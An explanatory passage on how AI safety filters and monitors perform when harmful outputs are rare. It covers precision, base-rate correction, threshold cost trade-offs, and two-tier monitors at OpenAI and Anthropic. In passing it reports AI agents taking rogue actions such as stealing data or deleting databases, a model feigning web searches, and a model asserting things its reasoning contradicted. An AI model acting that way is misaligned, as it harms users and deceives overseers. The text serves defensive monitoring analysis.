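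An operator can make better use of reading time by sampling outputs with high classifier scores more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose an operator has a million outputs and reads 2,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores. If 16 are dangerous, the estimate for that group is 80, because the operator read one in five. The operator also reads 2,000 of the other 990,000 and finds none that are dangerous, so the overall estimate is 80 in a million.

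That estimate is fragile because almost all the traffic is in the thinly sampled group. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous outputs in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with nearly 1,500 in that group. If the operator had found one, it would have represented 495 outputs, and the estimate would have risen from 80 to 575. Weighted sampling works well when the classifier rarely gives a dangerous output a low score, but an operator with a new filter does not yet know whether that is true.

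A related method, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample from this version and reweight its answers by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. The method estimates the risk for a given query, so an operator would still have to find out how often users send such queries.

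### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

If the operator knows a filter's recall and false positive rate, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the base rate. The flag rate is recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate), as in the precision formula. Solving for the base rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

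For the invented review, the formula gives (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 2%, the correct figure. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a smaller sample that people have labelled.

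When dangerous outputs are rare, the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. The earlier filter, with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate, flags 10.0085% of outputs when one in 10,000 is dangerous. If the operator enters the exact error rates, the formula returns one in 10,000. If the operator has measured the false positive rate as 9.9%, it returns about 0.13%, nearly 13 times too high. A measurement of 10.1% gives a negative base rate.

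Correcting a flag rate for false positives can produce a negative estimate, which analysts usually replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from peer reviews were similar, set the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate was below 3.2%, the judge's measured false positive rate. That rate came from three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs. A calibration set of that size can be adequate for common events but is too small for rare ones. If a much stricter filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless outputs, testing it on 100,000 of them would yield about 50 false alarms, give or take 14. That uncertainty, 0.014 percentage points, would still exceed a base rate of 0.01%.

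*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false positive rate. For Llama 3.1 8B on the review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, recall was 99.7% and the false positive rate about 87.3%. The denominator is the difference between them, about 0.124, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about eight.

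Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an extreme case, a customer-service agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers had confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags and no measurable recall, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and no adjustment can recover the true rate. The language model judging the conversations had often described the defects in its notes, but the developers had not connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. Where the gate reported some defects, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true rate would be three to six times the reported one.

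The correction also assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate on live traffic as on the calibration set. If attackers phrase dangerous requests in ways the calibration set lacks, recall will be lower than the operator believes and the corrected base rate will be too low.

### Forecasting from tests to deployment

Before release, developers have no traffic to sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a small set of test queries to a much larger deployment. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce the behaviour in one answer out of 10,000, and a single test answer would almost certainly miss it.

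They then look only at the ten riskiest queries. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the share of test queries that are at least as risky. With that share on a logarithmic scale, the points tend to fall on a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest query among 100,000, even if the test set had only 1,000.

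To test the method, the researchers had a model write queries seeking instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and measured how Claude models from 2024 responded. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. That margin is wide, but a developer may still be able to use such forecasts to judge whether a problem is likely to appear at all.

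Small risks also accumulate across queries. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 100,000 queries and a probability of one in 100,000 for each, that chance is 63%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than measuring the probability of any useful instructions. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and they drew both sets of queries from the same source. But real attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail. Because every misuse query was an attempt to get dangerous information, the forecasts don't estimate what share of ordinary traffic is dangerous.

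Williams and colleagues start from ordinary traffic instead. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. The rate of misbehaviour among the replacements is their forecast. For violent wrongdoing, they predicted 15.9 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 and observed the same rate. For extremism, they predicted 1.3 and observed 4.6. Their largest error was for a form of deception in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases and observed 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production environment closely enough.

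Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would persist, but they did better for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator that has measured the rate for one model can therefore use it as a reasonable first guess for the next, unless it has reason to expect a large change.

### What a lower base rate does to a good monitor

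*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for rogue actions such as stealing data or deleting a database. The best monitor used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to check each step of a run. It caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. The paper reports a precision of about 0.60, calculated for a test collection in which 639 of 7,935 runs (8.1%) were rogue.

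Felicia and colleagues describe their 8.1% rate as realistic and deliberately conservative, since it is well below the failure rates of 24% to 82% that they cite from other agent safety tests. But the designers of such tests choose tasks likely to provoke failures. Felicia and colleagues also write that genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation, which was one reason they generated their runs artificially. The 8.1% rate reflects the make-up of their test collection and is not evidence of how often deployed agents go rogue.

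At one rogue run in 10,000, with the same recall and false positive rate, the calculation becomes:

precision = (0.954 × 0.0001) / (0.954 × 0.0001 + 0.056 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0017

Precision falls from 60% to about 0.2%, or one correct flag in about 590. The table applies the same formula to a million runs at several base rates.

| Base rate | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
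| 8.1% (test collection) | about 77,300 | about 51,500 | 60% |
| 1% | 9,540 | about 55,400 | 15% |
| 0.23% (Cochrane reviews) | about 2,190 | about 55,900 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 56,000 | 0.17% |

At the Cochrane base rate, this monitor would have about the same precision as GPT-4o had when screening abstracts, because their likelihood ratios are similar (17 and 18).

The error rates come from only 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. Six of the clean runs caused false alarms, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from about 2.6% to 11.6%. Even at the lower end, precision would be under 0.4% if one run in 10,000 were rogue. Ordinary runs might cause fewer false alarms than the clean runs in this test, each of which had the same task as a rogue run. But for half the flags to be right at that rate of rogue runs, the false positive rate would have to be nearly 600 times lower than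 the measured one.

All these rates are per run. The collection's runs average 12.7 steps, so if false alarms occurred independently at each step, a rate of 5.6% per run would correspond to about 0.45% per step. An analyst who combined the per-step rate with a per-run base rate would underestimate the false alarms by a factor of 12.

### Where rates differ and where none are public

No single base rate fits every harm or product. In 322 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 presented information as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise, but it gave unsafe help involving self-harm in 3.7 per 100,000. Rates also changed between models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000, while extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than between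 successive models, so an operator needs to repeat the measurement.

The base rate also depends on the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company that sells a coding assistant therefore can't use the base rate of a general chatbot.

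The published figures also leave out some of the people who matter most to a weapons filter. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they argued that a model should not empower people to pursue harmful aims. Their first-stage classifier also missed about 10% of the relevant conversations, so their rates are probably slightly low. Williams and colleagues covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Someone seeking help with a weapon could easily be among those excluded.

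None of the 20 categories that OpenAI tracked is specific to biological or chemical weapons. There appears to be no public estimate of how often a deployed AI system gives workable help with these weapons, or of how often deployed agents take seriously harmful actions. Without such estimates, an operator can calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates, but the range may be very wide. If one run in ten million were rogue, the *StepShield* monitor would be right about once in 590,000 flags, compared with once in 590 if one run in 10,000 were rogue.

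## Setting the threshold and counting the cost

An operator can't choose how often dangerous outputs occur, but it can choose the filter's threshold, which determines how many false alarms it accepts for each extra dangerous output it catches. Systematic review teams make the same choice, but without a screener they would read every record. A screener that passes on 58% of the records, as GPT-3.5 did on the Cochrane searches, therefore still spares them 42% of the reading. Nobody reads an AI system's outputs by default, so every flag either gives a reviewer more work or withholds an answer from a user.

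### Work saved over sampling

Review researchers often measure a screener's benefit as work saved over sampling. The measure dates from *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006), which tested a classifier on 15 reviews of drug treatments. At 95% recall, the classifier reduced the reading for 11 of the reviews, and by half or more for three. Kusa (2024), in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation*, counts almost 40 publications that have used the measure and gives the formula:

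work saved over sampling = (TN + FN) / N − (1 − recall)

TN and FN are the true and false negatives, and N is the number of records. The first term is the workload saved. The second is what a team could have saved at the same recall by reading records at random, so the score for a screener with 95% recall counts only savings beyond 5%. The invented screener scores 0.883 − 0.05, or 83.3%.

The first term equals one minus the flag rate, so the formula reduces to recall minus flag rate (0.95 − 0.117 in the example).

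Kusa criticises the measure even for reviews. Adding false negatives to true negatives rewards a screener for its misses. At a fixed recall, the false negatives and the 1 − recall term are also constants for any one review, so they don't help compare screeners. Kusa rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 on every review, which turns the measure into specificity. Two of seven published models then swapped places in the average ranking over 15 reviews. The measure also ignores how long each document takes to read, as *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

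The measure shows savings that don't exist when it is applied to an output filter. If a filter catches every dangerous output and flags 58% of ten million answers, its score is about 42%, the same as for a review, but the operator has 5.8 million more items to read than without the filter. Switching the filter off and flagging every output both score zero, although the first requires no reading and the second requires reading everything.

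The score also barely reflects the false alarms that matter most to an operator. Kusa shows that as relevant items become rarer, the highest possible score approaches the recall. At 90% recall, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.05% removes 495,000 false alarms on ten million outputs, but raises the score only from 85% to just under 90%.

Reporting the number of flags alongside recall suits both tasks better. Figalová and colleagues report their screening results this way, with the number of records kept for possible full-text reading and the share of eligible papers found.

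### Ten million outputs a day

Suppose an AI system produces ten million outputs a day and 100 of them are dangerous. The table shows three operating points for that traffic. Two are those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the Cochrane comparison by Sanghera and colleagues. The third, a "strict filter", has an assumed recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the upper limit implied by the flag rate Anthropic measured on its own traffic. The hours are calculated at two minutes per flag.

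| Profile | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a day | Dangerous outputs caught | Flags per correct flag | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.000 | 58.1% | about 5.8 million | 100 | about 58,000 | about 194,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 5.1% | about 510,000 | about 90 | about 5,600 | about 17,000 |
| Strict filter | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.05% | about 5,090 | 90 | about 57 | about 170 |

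With eight-hour shifts, the GPT-3.5 profile would need about 24,000 reviewers each day, the GPT-4o profile about 2,100, and the strict filter 21. The number of flags per correct flag is the reciprocal of precision. *MetaRigor* (2026), a system that automates meta-analyses, reports this ratio as a measure of screening burden in literature reviews.

*Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* cites an average of one minute and $1.50 to screen a citation, which gives a rough price for reviewing flags. At that rate, a two-minute review costs $3, and the daily total would be about $17 million for the GPT-3.5 profile, $1.5 million for the GPT-4o profile and $15,000 for the strict filter. Reviewers who can judge biological weapons content would probably cost more.

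The 100 dangerous outputs are an assumption, since nobody has published a base rate for the gravest harms. If there were only ten, the number of flags would hardly change, but each correct flag would take about ten times as much review work. The false positive rate determines nearly all of the workload. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from email security. A team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, gets about 500 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 1.5% it gets about 750, yet the difference between the two rates would barely show on a test set with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

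An operator can also work backwards from the precision it needs, using the precision formula in the rearranged form that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

At 90% recall, the filter in the running example could wrongly flag at most one in about 12,300 harmless outputs if one flag in ten is to be correct. It could wrongly flag at most one in about 111,000 if half the flags are to be correct.

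### When a flag is worth its cost

Low precision does not by itself make a filter a bad bargain, because a miss may cost far more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a particular output is dangerous, c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless output, and c_FN the extra cost of missing a dangerous output rather than catching it. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting the output through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

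p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any output with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared the confidence of language-model moderators with how often they were right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 3 percentage points on harmful items but 73 points on benign ones, which the model tended to flag wrongly. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of items used to calibrate it. If half of those items were dangerous, a score of 0.99 means a 99% probability of danger in that mix. In the running example, where one output in 100,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.1%.

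How much weight to give missed cases and false alarms is a matter of judgement, and operators disagree. OpenAI put recall ahead of precision for biological content, whereas Google weights false alarms most heavily. Review researchers often leave out one of the two. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports that none of the five papers it examined that claimed to measure workload savings had accounted for the consequences of missing a study.

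A profile is better than no filter if missing one dangerous output is worse than raising all the false alarms that come with catching one. In the running example, that is about 58,000 false alarms for the GPT-3.5 profile, 5,600 for the GPT-4o profile and 56 for the strict filter.

These figures come from average precision, which can mislead an operator that already has a better option. Moving from the strict filter to the GPT-3.5 profile catches ten more dangerous outputs a day but adds about 5.8 million false alarms, or 580,000 for each extra catch. The marginal precision, the share of the added flags that are correct, is therefore about a tenth of the average. An operator that considers one miss as bad as 100,000 false alarms should prefer the strict filter to the GPT-3.5 profile, even though the GPT-3.5 profile is better than no filter.

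The GPT-4o profile is never the best of the three, no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because it catches almost no more than the strict filter. But this result assumes that the strict filter's recall is 0.90. If it were only 0.80, the GPT-4o profile would be the best choice whenever a miss was between about 49,000 and 552,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator that doesn't know its filter's recall therefore can't tell whether the threshold is right.

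### Whether catastrophic harm justifies any number of false alarms

Someone might argue that no number of false alarms is too many, because a dangerous output could lead to a catastrophe. This argument has some support if a false alarm costs $3. The GPT-3.5 profile then beats the strict filter if a miss costs more than about $1.7 million on average. If the worst case is a disaster that costs $100 billion, about one miss in 57,000 would have to cause it for the two to break even. The strict filter misses ten dangerous outputs a day, so that rate would mean one such disaster about every 16 years. That is a strong but not absurd assumption about a single AI system.

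The calculation assumes that each false alarm costs $3 however many there are, which is unrealistic because few operators could find 24,000 qualified reviewers. If an operator had only the 21 reviewers that the strict filter needs, and they read the GPT-3.5 profile's flags in random order, they would find about one dangerous output every 11 days, compared with 90 a day using the strict filter. Perfect recall in the first stage would be almost useless because nearly all the dangerous outputs would go unread among the false alarms.

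Automatic blocking removes the need for reviewers, but users lose the harmless answers it blocks by mistake. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, that is one harmless answer in 2,000, and the user can probably rephrase the question. At 58%, users lose most harmless answers and have little reason to stay. Those with dangerous requests can leave too, perhaps for a system with weaker safeguards. Even much lower rates can be a burden. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters adapted to Taiwan, reports from its developers' field experience that false positives can substantially degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

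Taken literally, the reply also implies that the filter should flag everything. If no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss, c_FN would be infinite and the threshold would fall to zero. This may be a sound argument for not answering certain kinds of question at all, but an operator that has decided to answer them can't use it to choose between a false positive rate of 58% and one of 0.05%.

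Catastrophic harm therefore justifies a low threshold, often even one that produces far more false alarms than correct flags. How low it should be depends on what the additional flags from lowering it further would catch, and whether anyone could handle them.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Few operators can credibly quantify the harm from a missed dangerous output. A common alternative is to choose a tolerable false positive rate, set the threshold to match, and measure the recall. Researchers report the result as recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%.

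This figure can differ greatly from the usual summary score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many no operator would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that read a language model's internal signals for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards. Some detectors had a high AUROC but caught only a small share of certain kinds of attack once the researchers limited false alarms.

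*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier should reason before it decides, using recall at a low false positive rate as the measure. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on a public collection of safety examples and tested it on nine benchmarks of prompts and answers. The model either wrote out its reasoning before choosing "safe" or "unsafe", or chose immediately. In both modes, its score was the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe", so the researchers could move the threshold.

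In the study, reasoning raised the accuracy of fine-tuned models by up to 11.1 percentage points. At the default threshold of 0.5, the safety classifier with reasoning had a recall of 76.9% but also flagged 15.3% of the harmless items. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, its recall fell to 13.8%, mostly because of the stricter threshold. Without reasoning, recall at the same limit was 40.0%, so reasoning lowered it by 26.2 percentage points.

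Reasoning pushed the scores towards zero or one, even when the model was wrong. In one case the model first gave a safe prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Once harmless items score as high as dangerous ones, no threshold can exclude the harmless items without also missing many of the dangerous ones.

The results for the classifier with reasoning, applied to the running example, also show how average and marginal costs diverge as a single classifier's threshold falls. The steps are approximate because the recall figures are averages over the benchmarks.

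| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | False alarms per catch, on average | False alarms per extra catch since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8% | 100,000 | 7,200 | – |
| 3% | 32.2% | 300,000 | 9,300 | 10,900 |
| 5% | 46.0% | 500,000 | 10,900 | 14,500 |
| 15.3% (default) | 76.9% | 1.53 million | 19,900 | 33,300 |

If a miss were as bad as 25,000 false alarms, the operator should choose the threshold with a 5% false positive rate from these four. The default threshold averages 19,900 false alarms per catch, but loosening the threshold from 5% to the default adds 33,300 false alarms for each extra catch. Even a 1% false positive rate, which researchers treat as a strict limit, would produce 100,000 false alarms a day, 20 times as many as the strict filter.

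The penalty for reasoning varied between models and tasks. At the 1% limit, Llama 3 8B without the extra training had a recall of 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. When the task was to spot answers about COVID-19 that the source text did not support, the reasoning model QwQ-32B did much better with reasoning (70.6% recall against 26.6%). Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall on that task to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues recommend this as a simple remedy, though it requires running the classifier twice.

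They also compared these word probabilities with confidence ratings the model stated on a scale from 0 to 100, a kind of rating some review screeners use. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, average recall at the 1% limit was 30.6% with word probabilities and 10.0% with stated ratings. On several benchmarks, the stated ratings caught nothing, probably because the model used too few distinct values for a strict threshold to separate the items.

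Later work found the same weakness at strict thresholds but disagreed about whether reasoning improves accuracy. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one small model with and without reasoning and found almost no difference in F1 score, 81.35 against 81.42. Running the reasoning again changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. At a 1% false positive rate, a separate label-only classifier had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a published reasoning model. These two models also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning model for text and images were at zero or one, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

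These studies are less independent than they look, because all three used models or training data from the GuardReasoner family. The largest model in any of them had 70 billion parameters, and reasoning might help much stronger models produce better-ordered scores. For now, the results are a good reason to test any classifier at the false positive rate the operator intends to use, because a classifier with better accuracy may have worse recall at that rate.

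### Keeping false alarms within the limit

A filter can exceed the false positive rate its threshold was chosen to meet. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to rate how likely emails were to be phishing, and used a validation set to choose thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. On new emails, the rate was 4.0% for Claude and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Claude used only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o only 10, so moving the threshold from one score to the next changed whether a large block of emails was stopped.

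Conformal calibration gives a firmer guarantee. The operator scores *n* items that it knows to be harmless and compares each new item with them:

p-value = (1 + number of harmless items scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the filter flags only items with a p-value of 1% or less, its expected false positive rate is at most 1%, as long as the new harmless items come from the same population as the old ones. To lower that limit to 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 old harmless items, and with exactly that many, the filter can flag only items that score above all of them.

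In the phishing test, this method reduced Claude's false positive rate to 0.8% and its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false positive rate fell to 0.1%, far below the limit, because its next available threshold was much stricter, and its recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%. When the researchers averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers, they got 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. An operator can therefore recover some recall without changing the model by using extra runs to get finer scores.

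The guarantee fails if the harmless items used to set the threshold differ from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions, and then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Calibrating on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but at the stricter threshold the detectors missed many attacks of some kinds. If the strict filter's false positive rate were five times the intended 0.05%, the running example would have about 25,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers would need over 830 hours to read the flags instead of 170.

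## Handling what the filter flags

Whether an operator can tolerate 5,000 or 25,000 false alarms a day depends on what it does with each flag. A review team reads every flagged paper in full and has weeks to do so. An operator can choose among several responses, which differ in how much harm a wrong flag does and how quickly the operator must decide.

### What can follow a flag

The times in this table are rough.

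| Response to a flag | Time to decide | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the exchange | Seconds | Computing, and perhaps a short pause |
| Software blocks the answer | Seconds | The user loses a harmless answer |
| Software pauses an agent | Seconds or minutes, while the agent keeps working | An interrupted task |
| A person reads the conversation | Hours or days | Staff time and the user's privacy |
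| The operator restricts or bans the account | Days or weeks | The user loses some or all access |
| A review team reads the full paper | Weeks | Staff time |

The filter can have the lowest precision when a second model checks what it flags, because harmless exchanges that pass the check still reach the user. For two of its GPT-5.6 models (July 2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If the classifiers detect a sign of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has finished. It then blocks the answer or resumes, so most false alarms at this stage cause only a short wait.

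Agents leave less room for delay because they act as well as write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent and looks for actions beyond the user's instructions, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether the agent may continue. This makes the user the second stage of review, which is sensible when the agent has exceeded its instructions but useless when the user intends harm.

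Action against an account can wait longer and draw on many flags, since OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages in a month has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, so a ban after one flag would be unreasonable. The chance of five or more is only about 0.017%. Someone who makes 20 dangerous requests would reach five flags more than 99% of the time, even if the filter caught only half of them.

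That calculation assumes independent errors, but in practice false alarms cluster. A virologist or security researcher asks borderline questions every day and can quickly collect five flags. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls account enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" for this reason and points legitimate security workers to a programme that gives vetted users wider access. The measures are also graded, so fairly weak evidence can lead to extra monitoring, while a ban needs much stronger evidence. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could add monitoring to an account, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the user.

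### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The biology monitor that OpenAI built for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 runs flagged content through a second model before blocking it. A fast topical classifier first identifies content about biology. A slower reasoning model then determines which class of the company's biological policy the content falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor checks all the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

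| Tier | What it must detect | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology, as opposed to other subjects | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or risky practical help, as opposed to other biology | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95. Its precision of 0.737, which is higher than that of the review screeners, measures how often flagged content is actually about biology. The share of flags that lead to dangerous content must be far smaller, because most talk about biology is harmless. Flags on harmless content hardly affect users, since a topical flag only triggers another check.

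The stated preference for recall over precision affects users at the second tier, where more than a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong in the test. The false positive rate depends on what share of the test cases were dangerous, which OpenAI did not report. If half were dangerous, the published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If one in five was dangerous, it flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. OpenAI chose many of the cases because they were borderline, so the rate on ordinary biology questions should be much lower.

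Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80, but this is only an illustration of how losses add up. When both tiers must flag an item, the correct formula is:

recall of the cascade = (share of dangerous items that tier one flags) × (share of those that tier two also flags)

OpenAI's figures measure neither factor. The 0.960 covers all biology content, most of it harmless. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognise as biology, or harder if the user hides the subject. The 0.838 comes from a test set built to include jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so recall on more typical dangerous requests may well be higher.

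The difference between the test sets is a bigger problem here than overlap between the tiers' errors. If both rates applied to the same dangerous items, the combined recall would be between 0.798 and 0.838, however much the errors overlap.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the two tiers working together, which removes the need to multiply.

| Subject | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
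|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than either check alone, presumably because a case counts as caught if the system flags the prompt or the answer. If so, two checks with independent errors would have caught 98.7% of cases in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. Checking the prompt as well as the answer halved the misses in biology but barely reduced them in cybersecurity, which suggests that the two checks overlook the same cybersecurity cases. The test set again mixed borderline conversations from real traffic with cases from investigators and synthetic examples, so 94.8% is not an estimate of recall in use and is not comparable with the 0.80. OpenAI also gave no precision or false positive rate with these figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the system flagged harmless conversations to reach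 this recall.

In an outside test, GPT-6 Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family, but it also refused more benign ones. The biosecurity group SecureBio sorted the requests in advance into those the system should refuse and those it should answer. According to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for Sol were 66.2% and 99%. The false positive rate therefore rose from about 1% to 4.7%, and the likelihood ratio fell from about 66 to 18. These results include refusals by the model itself, so they describe the whole set of safeguards and not only the monitor.

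### Anthropic's cascade

OpenAI's first tier checks whether content is about a particular subject, while the first stage that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic checks directly for danger. This stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces. They estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

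The full system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

The probe has nearly the same flag rate as the GPT-4o screener had in the Cochrane comparison. In the running example of ten million outputs a day, it would escalate 550,000, and people would need more than 18,000 hours a day to read them. A small model can check them instead. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because the system escalates a flagged exchange instead of refusing it. A screener as permissive as those used for reviews can therefore work as an internal step that few users notice.

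Suppose each stage catches 95% of the dangerous outputs it receives. About one in 5,800 of the outputs the probe escalates is dangerous, up from one in 100,000. The classifier flags about 5,000 of the escalated outputs, 90 of them correctly, so precision rises to nearly 2%. The cascade's recall is about 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
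|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about one fortieth as much computing as the single classifier and one eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Only part of this saving comes from working in stages. The single classifier used 5.4 times as much computing as the earlier cascade, but a factor of three came from an updated second-stage model with a more efficient pipeline, so staging itself accounted for a factor of about 1.8. The earlier cascade's small classifier still had to read all the traffic, which took about 77% of the cascade's computing. The probe removes most of that. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly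 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

The new system refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. The two figures would be nearly equal if almost every refusal were wrong, but neither document gives the share of refusals that were wrong.

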